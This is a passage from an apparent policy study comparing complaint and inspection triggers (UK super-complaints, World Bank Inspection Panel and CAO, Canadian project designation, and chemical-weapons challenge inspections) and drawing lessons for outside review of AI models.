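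A successful request can later be reversed. The minister designated Highway 413, near Toronto, in May 2021, but in October 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada found much of the assessment law unconstitutional because it reached too far into provincial matters. The minister stopped considering designations until Parliament amended the law, and in April 2024 the federal government agreed to let a court cancel the highway's designation.

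The Canadian minister also can't designate a project once the developer has substantially begun it, a cut-off that would be a serious problem for AI. It makes sense for a highway, because nobody can usefully assess a route once the road is built, builders need to know when objections will end, and outsiders usually know about the project before work starts. But outsiders often learn what an AI model can do only after its release, when the developer can still restrict or withdraw it.

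## Super-complaints in the United Kingdom: designated groups and a 90-day reply

Under British consumer law, only a group that the government has approved in advance can make a "super-complaint". The regulator must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days, and it has usually then acted on the problem. A similar right in Canada lets anyone ask the environment minister to designate a project, but ministers refuse most requests.

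### How section 11 works

Section 11 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* covers complaints that a feature of a UK market "is or appears to be significantly harming the interests of consumers". According to the Act's explanatory notes, a feature can be the market's structure or the conduct of the companies in it. The complaints first went to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) replaced in 2014. Punter Southall's *Short guide to super complaints* notes that several sector regulators can now receive them too. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, groups that the Treasury designates can complain to the Financial Conduct Authority.

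A group doesn't need to be a victim or allege that anyone has broken the law, so it can complain about a product that is legal but bad for consumers. The words "appears to be" keep the threshold fairly low. The group must present a reasoned case, with documented facts where it has them, but the regulator does the full investigation.

A government minister designates the groups by order. Each must appear to the minister to represent consumers of some kind, and the minister must publish any further criteria. The procedure came into force on 20 June 2003, according to Out-Law's *Protecting consumers with super-complaints* (2003), but the first designations took effect on 14 July 2004. Osborne Clarke's *Super complaint threat to advertisers hardens* names the three groups: the Consumers' Association (now Which?), the national association of Citizens Advice Bureaux, and the National Consumer Council.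 Later orders added specialists such as the Campaign for Real Ale (CAMRA), which represents beer drinkers and pub-goers.

The regulator's reply must state whether it will act, what it will do and why. The regulator can enforce existing law, study the market, pass the matter to another regulator, recommend new legislation, start an in-depth market investigation that can end in binding remedies, or take no action. It therefore has 90 days to produce a plan, and the work itself can take much longer.

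Section 11 sets no consequence for a late reply. The complainant could ask a court to order the regulator to reply, but the regulator would still decide what the reply said. The minister can change the 90-day period by order.

### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover the repayments on a loan or credit card if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Banks usually sold it with the loan. In September 2005 Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice, complained to the OFT that the policies were expensive, full of exclusions and often useless to the people who bought them. Some self-employed borrowers, for example, had paid for unemployment cover they could hardly ever claim on.

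Much of the evidence came from people who had visited Citizens Advice's local offices. Each of them knew about one bad policy, but the charity could see the same problem all over the country. The pharmacists with eleven dosing errors would benefit from a similar organisation that could compare their cases with those from other hospitals.

| Date | Step | Time since complaint |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Citizens Advice complains | |
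| December 2005 | OFT replies that it will study the market | 3 months |
| February 2007 | OFT refers the market to the Competition Commission | 1 year 5 months |
| January 2009 | Commission decides to ban sales of PPI alongside loans | 3 years 4 months |
| October 2009 | Tribunal sends the ban back after a challenge by Barclays | 4 years 1 month |
| October 2010 | Commission confirms the ban | 5 years 1 month |
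| April 2012 | Ban takes effect | 6 years 7 months |

The Competition Commission, which then carried out in-depth market investigations, found that banks faced little competition when they offered PPI to someone already taking out a loan. It decided to ban them from selling the insurance during the loan sale or for seven days afterwards. Barclays persuaded the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, that the Commission hadn't properly considered how the ban would inconvenience borrowers. The Commission spent another year reconsidering the ban and reached the same conclusion.

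Lenders eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation to PPI customers. Most of it resulted from rules issued in 2010 by the Financial Services Authority, then the financial regulator, rather than from the super-complaint. The rules told firms how to reassess complaints about past sales, and the banks challenged them in court and lost in 2011. The Authority had begun examining PPI sales in 2005, so it might well have acted without Citizens Advice. The super-complaint is more likely to have caused the market investigation and the ban, although many lenders had stopped selling the policies before the ban took effect.

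### A complaint about beer, and the wider record

CAMRA was less successful when it complained in July 2009 about "beer ties", contracts that require a pub's tenant to buy beer from the company that owns the pub, often at a high price. The OFT replied that October that it had found no competition problem causing significant harm to consumers, since drinkers could choose among many competing pubs, and it took no action.

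The *Enterprise Act* lets people contest decisions about whether to refer a market for investigation, so CAMRA was able to challenge this one in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. American petitioners usually can't do this after *Chaney*. The OFT agreed to consult the public and reconsider, but in October 2010 it reached the same conclusion. Parliament later regulated the largest pub companies, mainly to protect their tenants.

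There doesn't seem to be one official register of super-complaints to all the regulators. By a rough count, there were at least 13 between November 2004, after the first designations, and the end of 2018. Two led to full market investigations, into PPI and personal banking in Northern Ireland. Ten led to milder action, such as enforcement, recommendations or an agreement with the industry. The regulator rejected only the beer complaint outright. Which? filed another super-complaint in September 2025, about home and travel insurance.

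This is a far better record than that of American petitions about toxic chemicals or nuclear plants, most of which fail. But the comparison overstates the success of super-complaints, because "action" includes recommendations that a government could ignore. The British groups have also filed fewer than one super-complaint a year. They can choose their strongest cases, and they need to stay on good terms with a regulator they will approach again. With the same care, they might have done nearly as well without designation.

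### Police complaints without the deadline

Since November 2018, designated groups have also been able to complain about harmful features of policing in England and Wales. The police inspectorate, the police complaints watchdog and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, consider these complaints together. The 90-day deadline for publishing a reasoned response doesn't apply to them.

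Liberty, a human rights group, and Southall Black Sisters, which supports women facing violence, made the first complaint in December 2018. They objected that police were passing victims' and witnesses' details to immigration officials, which made people with uncertain immigration status afraid to report crimes. The three bodies published their report in December 2020. They largely agreed with the complaint and recommended that police stop sharing domestic abuse victims' information with immigration officials until the government had reviewed the practice.

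Two years is slow, but the report was a finished investigation, whereas the OFT's three-month reply about PPI only promised a study. Still, the deadline gave Citizens Advice an early public commitment that it could hold the regulator to. Nobody had a deadline for telling Liberty whether the police would change anything.

### Online safety

The newest version, under the Online Safety Act 2023, lets eligible organisations complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about online services whose features or conduct create a material risk of significant harm to users or the public, a significant adverse effect on freedom of expression, or some other significant adverse impact. *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* set out the procedure and came into force on 31 December 2025.

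No minister draws up a list of approved groups this time. Ofcom decides whether an organisation is eligible when it complains. The organisation must:

- represent users of online services, the public or a particular group of either;
- have governance that makes it independent of the services Ofcom regulates;
- routinely make a significant expert contribution to public discussion of online safety;
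- be likely to pay due regard to Ofcom's guidance.

A group can qualify even if it takes money from a technology company or has a company representative on its board, provided it can act independently. Individuals can't make super-complaints. They can report a problem through Ofcom's website, but Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) explains that the regulator has no power to investigate individual complaints.

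The complaint must identify the services involved and include relevant, current and objective evidence that Ofcom can verify. If the complaint concerns only one service or company, the group must also show that the issue is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. This extra test could matter for AI because the danger may come from one new model.

Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the group is eligible. The 90 days for its reply begin only when that period ends, even if Ofcom decides on eligibility early. A group that complains on 1 March should know by 31 March whether it qualifies and have a reasoned answer by 29 June. If Ofcom has found the group eligible within the past five years and the group's circumstances haven't changed, the eligibility decision takes at most 15 days. Ofcom must also publish a summary of the complaint and its response.

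Ofcom can pause either period while it waits for information from the complainant, but the regulations don't provide for a pause while it waits for the company. This avoids the circular delay that the EU's rules on expert alerts allow. However, the regulations provide no remedy if Ofcom answers late, and Ofcom doesn't have to open an investigation even if the complaint is sound.

The rules give Ofcom many grounds for rejecting a super-complaint. It must reject one if the same group filed another less than six months earlier, with a few exceptions. It may reject one that repeats a complaint it answered publicly in the past two years, unless circumstances have materially changed. It may also reject a complaint about a matter that a British court or another regulator is considering. The consumer group Which? warned in its response to Ofcom's consultation that Ofcom could use this last power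 to reject an important complaint because of a tangential overlap. The risk is greater for AI because several regulators can claim authority over it. A group can resubmit the complaint once the court or other regulator has finished, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### No complaints so far, and little room for AI

Ofcom had received no super-complaints by 16 July 2026, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), and there is no sign of one since, about AI or anything else. It is too early to call the procedure a failure, since Ofcom published its final guidance only in February and a well-documented complaint takes time to prepare. Ofcom had opened investigations into nearly a hundred services, according to *Making life safer online* by Griffiths (2026), its group director for online safety, but none of them can have begun with a super-complaint.

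A regulator can open an investigation within days without a super-complaint. In early January 2026, media reports said that people were using the AI chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real people on the social network X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) says that it contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. A super-complaint filed on 5 January might still have been awaiting an eligibility decision in early February. The super-complaint procedure is more useful for dangers that haven't made the news.

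The same case exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom could investigate X, where people shared the images, but it concluded that it couldn't investigate how Grok created them as a standalone tool. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it doesn't let users share content with each other, isn't a search service and can't generate pornography, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. Ofcom would have to reject a super-complaint about such a chatbot, even if there were strong evidence that it gave wrong doses for children. Griffiths notes that the Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, gives the government power to bring more generative AI services within the rules.

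### Should anyone choose the complainants?

Designation is meant to keep a regulator's staff from spending time on weak requests. Ministers told Parliament that the criteria for online safety super-complaints would admit a wide range of groups while reducing vexatious complaints (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*, 2025). Groups that expect to complain again have a reason to avoid weak complaints, which would hurt their reputation. A short list of groups also makes a firm deadline easier to meet. A regulator that gets one complaint a year can promise a careful answer in 90 days, but it would struggle if it got a thousand.

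The eligibility criteria mainly disadvantage people who discover a problem outside their usual field. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on its guidance describes an objection from Which? that a group representing older people might notice that a website is harming them without ever having published anything on online safety. A new group formed to address a new danger might have no record of public comment at all. Ofcom replied that every group must meet all the criteria, though it may still look informally at a complaint from one that doesn't.

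A test based on public commentary can favour campaigners over the people who see the harm. The hospital pharmacists have the expertise on doses that the complaint needs, but they would probably fail the test, even if the law covered the chatbot, because they don't routinely contribute to debates on online safety. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, would have a better chance because it regularly comments on AI companies.

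Joint complaints offer a way round this. Ofcom has to check only the lead group's eligibility, so the pharmacists could supply the evidence and an established charity could lead the complaint. The Antisemitism Policy Trust wanted Ofcom to vet the other groups as well, and the Middle Tech Coalition, an industry body, feared that "less valid" organisations would use joint complaints to campaign. Ofcom decided to keep checking only the lead group. That seems right, because bad evidence is just as easy to reject when an unknown group supplies it. But the pharmacists would still have to find a willing partner, which could be difficult if their complaint was unpopular or established charities had other priorities.

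Who chooses the groups also matters. Ministers might leave out groups that embarrass them, or prefer ones that depend on public money. The government funded the National Consumer Council, one of the first three groups designated, and later abolished it and moved its work to a new body. But the government also designated Liberty for police complaints, even though Liberty regularly takes it to court. Under the online safety rules, the regulator chooses instead of ministers, so it decides who may make formal demands of it. The EU's scientific panel has the same problem, because the Commission appoints its members.

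Published criteria limit favouritism under either arrangement, but they need to be clear. Meta complained that Ofcom's draft guidance didn't explain how a group could tell whether it had "contributed significantly" to public debate. Meta has an interest in keeping complainants out, but a small charity deciding whether to spend months on a complaint would want to know the same thing.

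## World Bank projects: requests from the people affected

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as dams, roads and schools. Normally only people whom a project harms or may harm can request an inspection, but any two of them with a common concern are enough. In Britain, by contrast, a designated group can make a super-complaint without having suffered any harm itself.

People affected by a World Bank project can apply to the Inspection Panel, which the Bank created in 1993. Its three members serve a single five-year term and can't work for the World Bank Group afterwards. The Panel examines whether the Bank followed its own policies, for instance on moving people off their land, not whether the borrowing government behaved well. The Bank's Board decides whether an investigation goes ahead, and its executive directors represent member governments, including borrowers. By May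 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, or about six a year, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026).

### From request to authorisation

The World Bank (2025) adopted the current procedure in a resolution that March. Requesters write to the Panel, describing the harm and their attempts to raise it with Bank staff. The Panel registers the request and notifies the Bank's management, which then has 21 business days to show that the Bank has followed its policies or intends to. The Panel has another 21 business days to decide whether the request is eligible and recommend whether to investigate.

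If the Panel recommends one, the Board "will authorize" it without judging the merits. The directors may discuss only six technical points:

- whether at least two people with common concerns in the borrowing country made the request;
- whether they assert that a serious breach of Bank policy has harmed them or is likely to;
- whether they assert that they told management and got an inadequate response;
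- whether the matter concerns procurement, which the Panel doesn't handle;
- whether the request is in time, which for newer projects means within 15 months of the loan's closing date;
- whether the Panel has dealt with the matter before, unless the requesters assert that there is new evidence.

This test has a low threshold, because several of its points concern only what the requesters assert. People can also submit a request before the Board approves a project, when the Bank can still change the design cheaply.

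The time limits are weaker. The resolution does not specify how many days the Board has to decide, and it sets no consequence for lateness. Two representatives of a Belgrade human rights group filed a request about a loan to Serbia on 31 March 2024, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Board Approves Panel Recommendation Not to Investigate*. On 18 December 2025, more than 20 months later, the Board accepted the Panel's advice not to investigate.

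Even an authorised investigation may never begin. The Bank must first offer the requesters and the borrowing government a chance to settle their dispute. If both accept within 30 business days, the Panel waits for up to a year, or 18 months if they agree to extend the talks. If they reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case without determining whether the Bank broke its rules. A family that wants its field back may well prefer a settlement to an investigation report. The parties can keep the agreement secret.

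### How the Board used its veto

The Panel grew out of a dispute over the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. In 1991 the Bank's president appointed Bradford Morse to lead an independent review, according to the Panel's official history (World Bank Inspection Panel, 2018). Morse's team reported that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and the Board created the Panel as a permanent body the following year. But the founding resolution let the Board decide whether to accept the Panel's recommendations and did not limit its grounds for refusing them.

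The Panel recommended six investigations before the rules changed in 1999. The Board refused or narrowed all of them:

| Project | Year of recommendation | Board's response |
|---|---|---|
| Arun III dam, Nepal | 1994 | Authorised, but limited to certain policies |
| Planafloro land and forest project, Brazil | 1995 | Refused, with a later review of progress |
| Yacyretá dam, Argentina and Paraguay | 1996 | Refused, but allowed a more limited review |
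| Itaparica resettlement, Brazil | 1997 | Refused |
| Singrauli power stations, India | 1997 | Authorised only as a desk study in Washington |
| Ecodevelopment in national parks, India | 1998 | Refused |

The Itaparica case shows how a government could prevent an investigation. A dam on the São Francisco river had displaced about 40,000 people in the late 1980s, and the Bank was paying for irrigated farms to replace their land. In 1997 a farmworkers' union complained that much of the irrigation was still unfinished. The Panel recommended an investigation. Before the Board decided, Brazil presented a plan to spend about $290 million completing the work, and the Board concluded that an investigation was unnecessary.

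This decision had some justification. The farmers needed water more than a report on the Bank's supervision, and the Panel had no money to offer them. But the request had probably helped to produce the plan, and refusing the investigation removed the pressure on Brazil to carry it out. Nobody established why the Bank had let the problem last so long.

The Bank's General Counsel proposed changing the rules to let management challenge requesters' eligibility and determine whether the Bank or the borrower had caused the harm, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Inspecting the Inspectors* (1998). Campaign groups wanted the rules to give the Panel more discretion.

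In April 1999 the Board adopted clarifications that largely settled the dispute over the trigger in the Panel's favour. They introduced the rule that directors may consider only whether a request is technically eligible. They also barred management from lobbying the Board about a request outside the formal process, and limited management's initial response to steps the Bank could take by itself. That limit would have excluded Brazil's $290 million plan. The 2025 resolution keeps all these rules.

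The borrowing governments also got a concession on how harm is assessed. The Panel must compare people's situation with what it would have been without the project, so a village that never receives a promised clinic has no case if the project left it no worse off.

### What changed after 1999

The Board appears to have authorised every investigation the Panel has recommended since then. By the later 2010s the Panel had investigated 34 of its 89 registered requests, nearly all of them under the new rules. The Panel may also have become more careful about what it recommended, but the change from the 1990s is too large for that to be the main reason.

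The first big case after the clarifications concerned a plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers onto land in Qinghai, in western China, where Tibetans and Mongols lived. The International Campaign for Tibet, a Washington-based group, filed a request in June 1999. Under the rules, a foreign group can represent affected people only if those people say they have no suitable local representative and the Board agrees. The Board avoided deciding whether the Campaign qualified by using its separate power to order an investigation itself that September.

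The Panel reported in 2000 that the Bank had broken several of its policies, including those on environmental assessment. Management offered to do more studies, but some directors wanted further conditions. China then withdrew its request for the loan and said it would pay for the project itself. The investigation kept the Bank out of a badly prepared project, but it couldn't protect the people living there because the government no longer needed the Bank's money.

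### The ombudsman that can start without the Board

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has a separate complaints body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The CAO also covers the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investors. Under the IFC/MIGA policy for the CAO, the head of the CAO decides whether to investigate based on three criteria: preliminary signs of harm, preliminary signs that the IFC or MIGA broke its environmental and social policies, and a plausible link between the harm and the breach.

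| | Inspection Panel | CAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Two or more affected people | Any affected person or group |
| Earliest time | Before the Board approves the project | After the Board approves the project |
| Time before a decision | 42 business days, plus the Board's time | 150 business days, plus extensions |
| Who decides | The Board, on technical points | The head of the CAO |
| Can it start without a request? | No, unless the Board or a director asks | Yes |

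The CAO takes longer because it spends up to 90 business days finding out whether the complainant and the company would rather negotiate. People who need a quick decision might do better with the Panel, even though the Panel must go to the Board.

Management has 10 business days to object to a CAO decision to investigate, and can do so only on technical grounds. The Board then has 10 business days to respond, although it can give itself more time. If it doesn't respond in time, the investigation goes ahead by default.

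When the Bank drafted this procedure, Inclusive Development International's *Joint Comments on CAO Policy* (2021) warned that it "risks politicizing a technical decision". In June 2023 the CAO decided to investigate IFC's investments in six Cambodian microlenders, and IFC management used the procedure to ask the Board for a review. *Cambodia* (2023), by the Cambodian human rights group LICADHO, called the request unprecedented. The Board extended its deadline to 28 July, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2023). Management later withdrew its objection and the investigation continued.

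### Who is affected?

The Panel's test is wider in one respect than the American rules on standing to sue. Requesters must show that a breach of Bank policy has directly affected their rights or interests, or is likely to, so villagers can object to a dam before it floods their village. Requesters don't need a lawyer or a legal claim against the Bank.

Requiring requesters to be affected by the project keeps complaints based on first-hand knowledge. It also makes it harder for a distant campaign group to oppose a project in the name of local people who want it. The Ermineskin Cree Nation had a similar worry when outsiders asked Canada to assess a coal mine that the Nation expected to benefit from.

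The test works badly for dangers that threaten everyone a little. The CAO rejects complaints that focus exclusively on "global impacts of a global public good", which would presumably include a complaint only about a power station's effect on the climate. A similar rule for AI would let two parents complain if a chatbot had given wrong doses for their children, and the hospital pharmacists could represent them if the parents authorized it in writing. A biologist who found that a model could help someone make a weapon would probably have no standing to trigger a review, because she would be in no more danger than anyone else.

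Inclusive Development International wanted the CAO to accept some complaints from organisations that a project had not directly affected. This could help when a danger is global or when local people are afraid to complain. The current policy still requires complaints to come from an affected person or their representative, but it lets the CAO's head start the process without a complaint.

### Reprisals

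People who complain about a World Bank project may be accusing their own government, employer or lender. In August 1999 Chinese police detained two foreign researchers and their Tibetan translator, who had gone to see the Qinghai project area. In March 2015 Ethiopian authorities arrested Omot Agwa, a pastor, and later charged him under an anti-terrorism law. The year before, he had interpreted for the Panel when it visited people who said that a Bank-financed programme was contributing to their forced relocation. Whether or not he was arrested for that work, his arrest gave other interpreters reason to hesitate.

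Both the Panel and the CAO keep requesters' identities confidential if asked. Accountability Counsel (2021), a nonprofit that supports complainants, urged the Panel to state this clearly in its procedures. But confidentiality offers little protection when only a few families lost land in the way the complaint describes. Panel requesters must also explain how they raised the problem with the Bank before applying, and raising it may already have exposed them. The CAO asks complainants whether they have tried to resolve the matter, but accepts the complaint even if they haven't.

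The CAO's best protection is that nobody has to sign a complaint. Its head, the Bank's president, the Board or management can request an initial examination when people "may be subject to, or fear, reprisals". The Panel can't start an investigation on its own, which the Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* calls "a significant gap". An individual director can ask for one in a serious case, but may represent the government that the requesters fear.

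Investigators also have to reach the people affected. The Panel needs the borrowing government's consent to inspect a project in its territory. The CAO has somewhat better access because IFC's contracts with companies must let it visit their projects and read the relevant records, subject to local law.

### From a finding to a remedy

After the Panel reports, management has six weeks to propose an action plan, and it must consult the affected people. The Panel can't propose a remedy of its own. It may tell the Board whether the consultation was adequate, but at that stage it may not say whether the plan is adequate. The Board may later ask for independent checks on whether management has carried out the plan.

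Before the Board decides, requesters who sign a confidentiality agreement can read the full report in the Bank's country office on two consecutive working days, but they may not copy or photograph any of it. The Bank publishes the report within two weeks of the Board's decision. By then, the requesters have lost their best chance to use it to argue for a better plan.

The CAO can recommend remedies, but the Cambodian case shows that this may achieve little. In a report that went to the Board in October 2025, the CAO concluded that IFC had broken its sustainability policies and that this had harmed borrowers, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). Management replied that those policies didn't cover microfinance.

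In June 2026 the IFC Board announced that there had been no breach, but it approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants, which includes a local facilitator to help them seek easier repayment terms (IFC, 2026). IFC also promised to support a financial ombudsman in Cambodia and better certification for about 65,000 credit officers.

The Board had an arguable point. If IFC's policies don't cover consumer protection in lending, the CAO shouldn't create a new rule just to find that IFC broke it. But IFC had raised the question of scope in 2023 and then dropped it. Because the Board settled the question only after the investigation, the complainants spent three more years proving a case that it then ruled was outside the policy. The result was also odd, because there was a plan to address harm but no admission that IFC had done anything wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia*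 (2026) criticized the lack of a remedy for millions of other indebted borrowers.

Janine Ferretti, head of the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), announced her resignation the next day. In July the Board went further and told the CAO to suspend its remaining cases about consumer protection in microfinance and accept no new ones until the Board had discussed the policy. The CAO's *IFC Board Decision on CAO Cases Relating to Financial Consumer Protection* (2026) lists nine such cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The CAO was also to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the special plan's help instead of an investigation.

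The default start did not protect these people. It stops the Board from blocking a single investigation by staying silent, but the Board can still remove a whole subject from the CAO's work. Australia's Parliament did something similar when it ended the right to reopen decisions like the one on salmon farming.

Courts offer little help. Indian fishers and farmers living near a power station that IFC had financed sued IFC, whose handling of the project the CAO had already criticised. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that IFC didn't have absolute immunity from lawsuits. The lower courts then held that IFC was still immune in this case because the core of the complaint concerned conduct in India.

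### A merger with its rules still unwritten

The Board's March 2025 resolution made the Panel and the Bank's Dispute Resolution Service separate bodies that each report to the Board. On 8 June 2026 the Boards of the World Bank Group decided to merge both with the CAO into one Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) said that the merger would simplify the process for complainants and that the existing rules would apply in the meantime.

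A single body would be easier to find, because people affected by a project with both public and private finance currently have to work out which institution paid for what. Two campaigners say in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the Board denied people near a jointly financed hydroelectric project in Bhutan access to the CAO.

The new mechanism's independence is less certain. In *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the Bretton Woods Project objected that the Bank published the final recommendations only after the Board had approved the merger. More than 50 groups asked for a role in choosing the new head, since the CAO's policy reserves two places on its selection committee for civil society.

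In November the Boards chose Um Woo-chong, a former managing director general of the Asian Development Bank, who will take office on 18 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026). He knows development banks well, but complainants may wonder whether he will see projects the way the people managing them do. Until he starts, the Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, is also running the CAO.

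The Bank has promised "non-regression", meaning that the new rules shouldn't weaken existing protections. Under a strict reading, the new head could open investigations into public as well as private projects, accept complaints before a project is approved, and act without a complaint when people are afraid. The Panel's shorter deadlines would also remain. The Bank could instead average the two sets of rules and claim that neither group had lost much overall. But a faster process afterwards would do little for a community that had lost its right to complain before a dam was approved.

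## Chemical weapons: inspections that go ahead unless stopped

A disputed CAO investigation goes ahead if the World Bank's directors miss their deadline to respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, applies a much stronger version of this rule to governments. Any member state can demand an inspection of a site in any other member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state is known to have made such a demand.

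### Twelve hours to say no

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW has an Executive Council of 41 member states and a staff, the Technical Secretariat, which includes the inspectors. The inspectors routinely inspect sites that governments have declared. Under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), a member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place under another member's control, declared or not.

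The requesting state must identify the country and the site, say which rule it thinks the other state may have broken, and provide the information behind its suspicion. It sends the request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks only that the request is complete, and helps the state fix it if it isn't. Preparations then begin, and the Council's discussions cannot delay them.

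The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A member that finds the suspicion sincere but weak therefore has no proper ground for voting to stop the inspection. Delegates also have only 12 hours after the request reaches the Council to get instructions from their capitals and vote.

Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of all 41 members, which means 31, so 11 members can let it go ahead by not voting. An abstention or absence therefore helps the requesting state as much as a vote in its favour. On the EU's scientific panel, by contrast, an expert who doesn't vote generally makes an alert less likely.

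The two states in the dispute can't vote, which makes an inspection even harder to stop. Ukraine has a Council seat for 2026–2028 and Russia does not (Kohanets, *Ukraine Elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026–2028 as Russia Loses Bid*). If Ukraine demanded an inspection in Russia, 40 members could vote. Stopping the inspection would still take 31 votes, so any ten members could let it go ahead by not voting to stop it. If Russia also had a seat, nine would be enough.

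The Council looks more closely at the request after the inspection. It considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right. If it finds abuse, it must consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost. Most of the other procedures require outsiders to justify a review before it starts, but here a government with a weak case can still get its inspection, though it may be held accountable for the request afterward.

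### The test-ban treaty reverses the burden

Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approved the request within 96 hours. Nobody can use this procedure yet because the treaty is not in force. All 44 listed states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

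The same division of opinion can produce opposite results under the two treaties. Leaving aside the rule that the two states in dispute can't vote, the results would be:

| Council members' views | Chemical weapons: 31 of 41 votes needed to stop | Test ban: 30 of 51 votes needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| One third for, one third against, one third abstain | About 14 votes to stop: goes ahead | 17 votes in favour: blocked |
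| 40% for, 60% against | About 25 votes to stop: goes ahead | About 20 votes in favour: blocked |
| 60% for, 40% against | About 16 votes to stop: goes ahead | About 31 votes in favour: goes ahead |
| 20% for, 80% against | About 33 votes to stop: blocked | About 10 votes in favour: blocked |

If every member takes a side, the two rules give opposite results whenever support for the inspection is between about 27% and 57%. Abstentions widen that range, and diplomats often abstain. In April 2018 Russia asked the OPCW's Council to approve a joint investigation into the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained, so it failed. A challenge inspection that met the same opposition would have gone ahead, because stopping it would have taken 31 votes.

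The test-ban treaty's drafters had reasons to be stricter. An inspection under that treaty could last 60 days, with an extension of up to 70 more, and cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. It could include drilling if a majority of the Council agreed. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons covers one site for at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. A nuclear explosion also shakes the ground, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations can detect it, so the requesting state would often have measurements to show the Council. A small chemical workshop leaves no comparable signal, so a government that suspected one might never persuade 30 others to approve an inspection.

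Once a test-ban inspection had begun, however, the burden would shift to the states that wanted to stop it. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the inspectors would send the Council a progress report within 25 days of its approving the inspection. They could then continue unless a majority of all members, 26 of 51, voted within 72 hours to stop them. The penalties for abuse are also harsher, since the Council could suspend a state's rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council.

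### Protecting secrets while answering the suspicion

Few governments would accept inspections at such short notice if foreigners could read everything they found. The convention deals with this through "managed access", which lets the inspected state hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons but requires it to address the suspicion in some other way. The main deadlines come from an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

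| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry | The Director-General tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another that contains it |
| Within 36 hours | The state brings the team to the boundary |
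| Within 108 hours | The state gives the team access inside the requested boundary |
| Up to 84 hours | The team inspects the site |
| Within 72 hours of the team's return to base | The team submits a preliminary report |

The 108 hours include up to 72 hours of negotiation over the boundary. If inspectors suspect that a military research centre is making nerve agent, and one of its laboratories contains a secret radar, the state can cover the radar, log off the computers and remove sensitive papers. It can insist that the inspectors' instruments show only whether listed chemicals are present, or that only one inspector enters the room. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected breach. For instance, it might lift part of the cover or let the inspectors look in from the doorway.

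The state may limit access to protect national security, but not to hide a breach of the treaty. If it obstructs the inspectors, they can't force their way in, but they must report how much access they got. Every member state receives the final report, so other governments would know about a refusal, though it might not prove guilt.

Managed access still gives a dishonest state some room to cheat. The state has four and a half days before it must let anyone inside, and inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so it could easily remove documents that way, but not a production line. Inspectors can take air and soil samples just outside the boundary while they wait. Limiting the tests to listed chemicals protects commercial secrets but could miss an unlisted poison. Britain considers it highly likely that Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine,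 which is unlisted, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

To meet the deadlines, inspectors must also be able to travel and work at short notice. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that by 31 May 2025, 51 states had not named their required entry points, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in October 2026 the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the OPCW might have to cut core activities because the United States and other members had not paid their dues on time.

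### Why has nobody used it?

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the convention. Yet the OPCW confirmed in July 2025 that no state had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, and there is no sign of a later request. In November 2026 Britain was still calling for other kinds of inquiry into suspected chemical attacks in Ukraine and Sudan, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

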